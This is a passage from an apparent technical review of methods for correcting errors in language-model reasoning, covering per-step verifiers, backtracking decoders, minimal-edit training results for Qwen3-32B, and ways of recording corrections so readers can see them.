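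Each step requires at least one call to the verifier, but the correction comes before any later step can depend on the mistake. The result is also easy to follow, since every step makes a single claim. The model writes the replacement itself and then continues from it, which helps faithfulness. However, the model has also read the verifier's diagnosis, which may have shaped the accepted steps, and a reader who sees only those steps will miss it.

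Larger rewrites can also change what a text was meant to convey. Huang reports a comparison of two systems, EFEC and RARR, which revise finished drafts using the same retrieved evidence. On answers to factual questions, EFEC raised the evidence-support score by 12.9 points but preserved the original intent in only 16 percent of drafts. RARR raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90 percent. The same ordering held when the drafts were chains of reasoning. A rewritten step may therefore be better supported by the evidence but no longer provide what the next step needs.

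### Going back further

Deleting everything from the mistake onwards also removes any later steps that depend on it. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) describes a simple version for summaries. When a detector flags a token, the decoder deletes it and tries another. If no alternative passes, it deletes the previous token as well, and so on. If the number of decoding steps reaches ten times the maximum summary length, the decoder stops backtracking and decodes greedily.

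The unit of correction can also be larger. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the model locates its first wrong step, then the system cuts the chain just before it and has the model continue from there. In *KG-Reasoner* (2026), the model works with a graph of entities and their relations. If an entity cannot support further reasoning, the model returns to the previous entity and looks for another path.

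Waiting until the reasoning gets stuck would not help with the Microsoft question, because Seattle is in a state with a capital and the chain can continue from the wrong city to Olympia. A detector that checks each sentence for truth would also find no false statements after the first sentence. The system has to detect the error when the city is named, or compare the finished answer with an outside source.

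If it does find the city, going back can work well, as it did when Ko and colleagues deleted a cliff token and let the model choose again. The model writes the new steps with the corrected fact already in the text. These steps are much like the resampled sentences that models responded to most strongly in *Thought Branches*. The finished chain also reads as continuous prose, although it no longer shows the abandoned attempt.

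Revisiting an error means deleting text and searching for a replacement. Huang points out that a method allowed to revisit its errors gets opportunities that a single pass does not. A fair comparison therefore gives both methods the same number of tokens or the same time, which the single-pass method could use to generate more chains.

### Training on small corrections

Another option is to make small corrections during training so that none are needed later. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, did this for instructions about how to reason, such as to think in Chinese or to avoid commas. An editor, either a script or GPT-5, finds the first place where a chain breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible. The model continues from the edit, and the process repeats until the chain complies. The model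 then learns the correction only from the replaced spans, which average fewer than two tokens.

The table gives results for Qwen3-32B in percent. The last column shows how well the model solved olympiad problems when it had no instruction to follow.

| Training | Chains that follow the instruction | With new kinds of instruction | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Edited chains, learning from every token | 40 | 5 | 61 |
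| Complete chains written by GPT-5 | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Edited tokens only, prepared once | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edited tokens only, renewed during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

Training on complete chains from GPT-5 taught the model the instructions almost as well but lowered its score on the olympiad problems by 18 points. When the model trained on its own edited chains, the results depended heavily on whether it learned from every token or mainly from the corrected ones. Placing a small correction precisely therefore mattered more than providing a complete good example.

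None of these corrections concerned facts, but a further experiment shows where factual corrections might fall short. Yakovleva and colleagues taught the model to draft a response, review it against a requirement and revise it if necessary. Of 631 first drafts that broke the requirement, the model detected and revised only 18 percent, and 62 percent of those revisions succeeded. About nine in ten faulty drafts therefore went unrepaired, mostly because the model did not detect the fault.

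After such training, the model generates the corrected token without a decoder intervening while it answers. Its chains are then on-policy by definition, but that alone does not make them faithful.

### Showing the reader what changed

Some systems already show users their doubts or corrections, but in units larger than a token. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that checks reasoning steps against evidence from the web and flags doubtful ones for the user to examine. In *Only Say What You Know* (2026), each sentence of the reasoning is labeled reliable, unreliable or nonverifiable, and the system revises the final answer to rest on the reliable ones. The agent in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) must give a concrete reason whenever it abandons a path, and it keeps a lesson from the failure when it returns to the earlier state.

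A decoder could keep a similar record of each token it replaced. If the model samples its tokens, the software can use the same random number to sample from the original and corrected predictions, so that any difference between the two sampled tokens comes from the correction rather than chance.

Marking a correction in the chain could change the steps that follow, because the model reads the mark too. When Gupta and Kumar prompted a model to verify each step and write "CORRECTION:" when it found an error, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 28.8 to 19.8 percent. Much of that loss may come from the checking rather than the label, but keeping the record in a separate file avoids any risk from the label, and an interface can still highlight the changed words for a reader.

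Such a record is more useful when corrections are rare. With Sun's adapter, it would highlight dozens of words in a single chain, many of them as uninformative as "the". Gupta and Kumar's method would mark one or two places per problem, so a reader could examine each of them. The record would still show only the local change. To learn what the model would have written after "Seattle", someone would have to rerun the rest of the chain without the correction.
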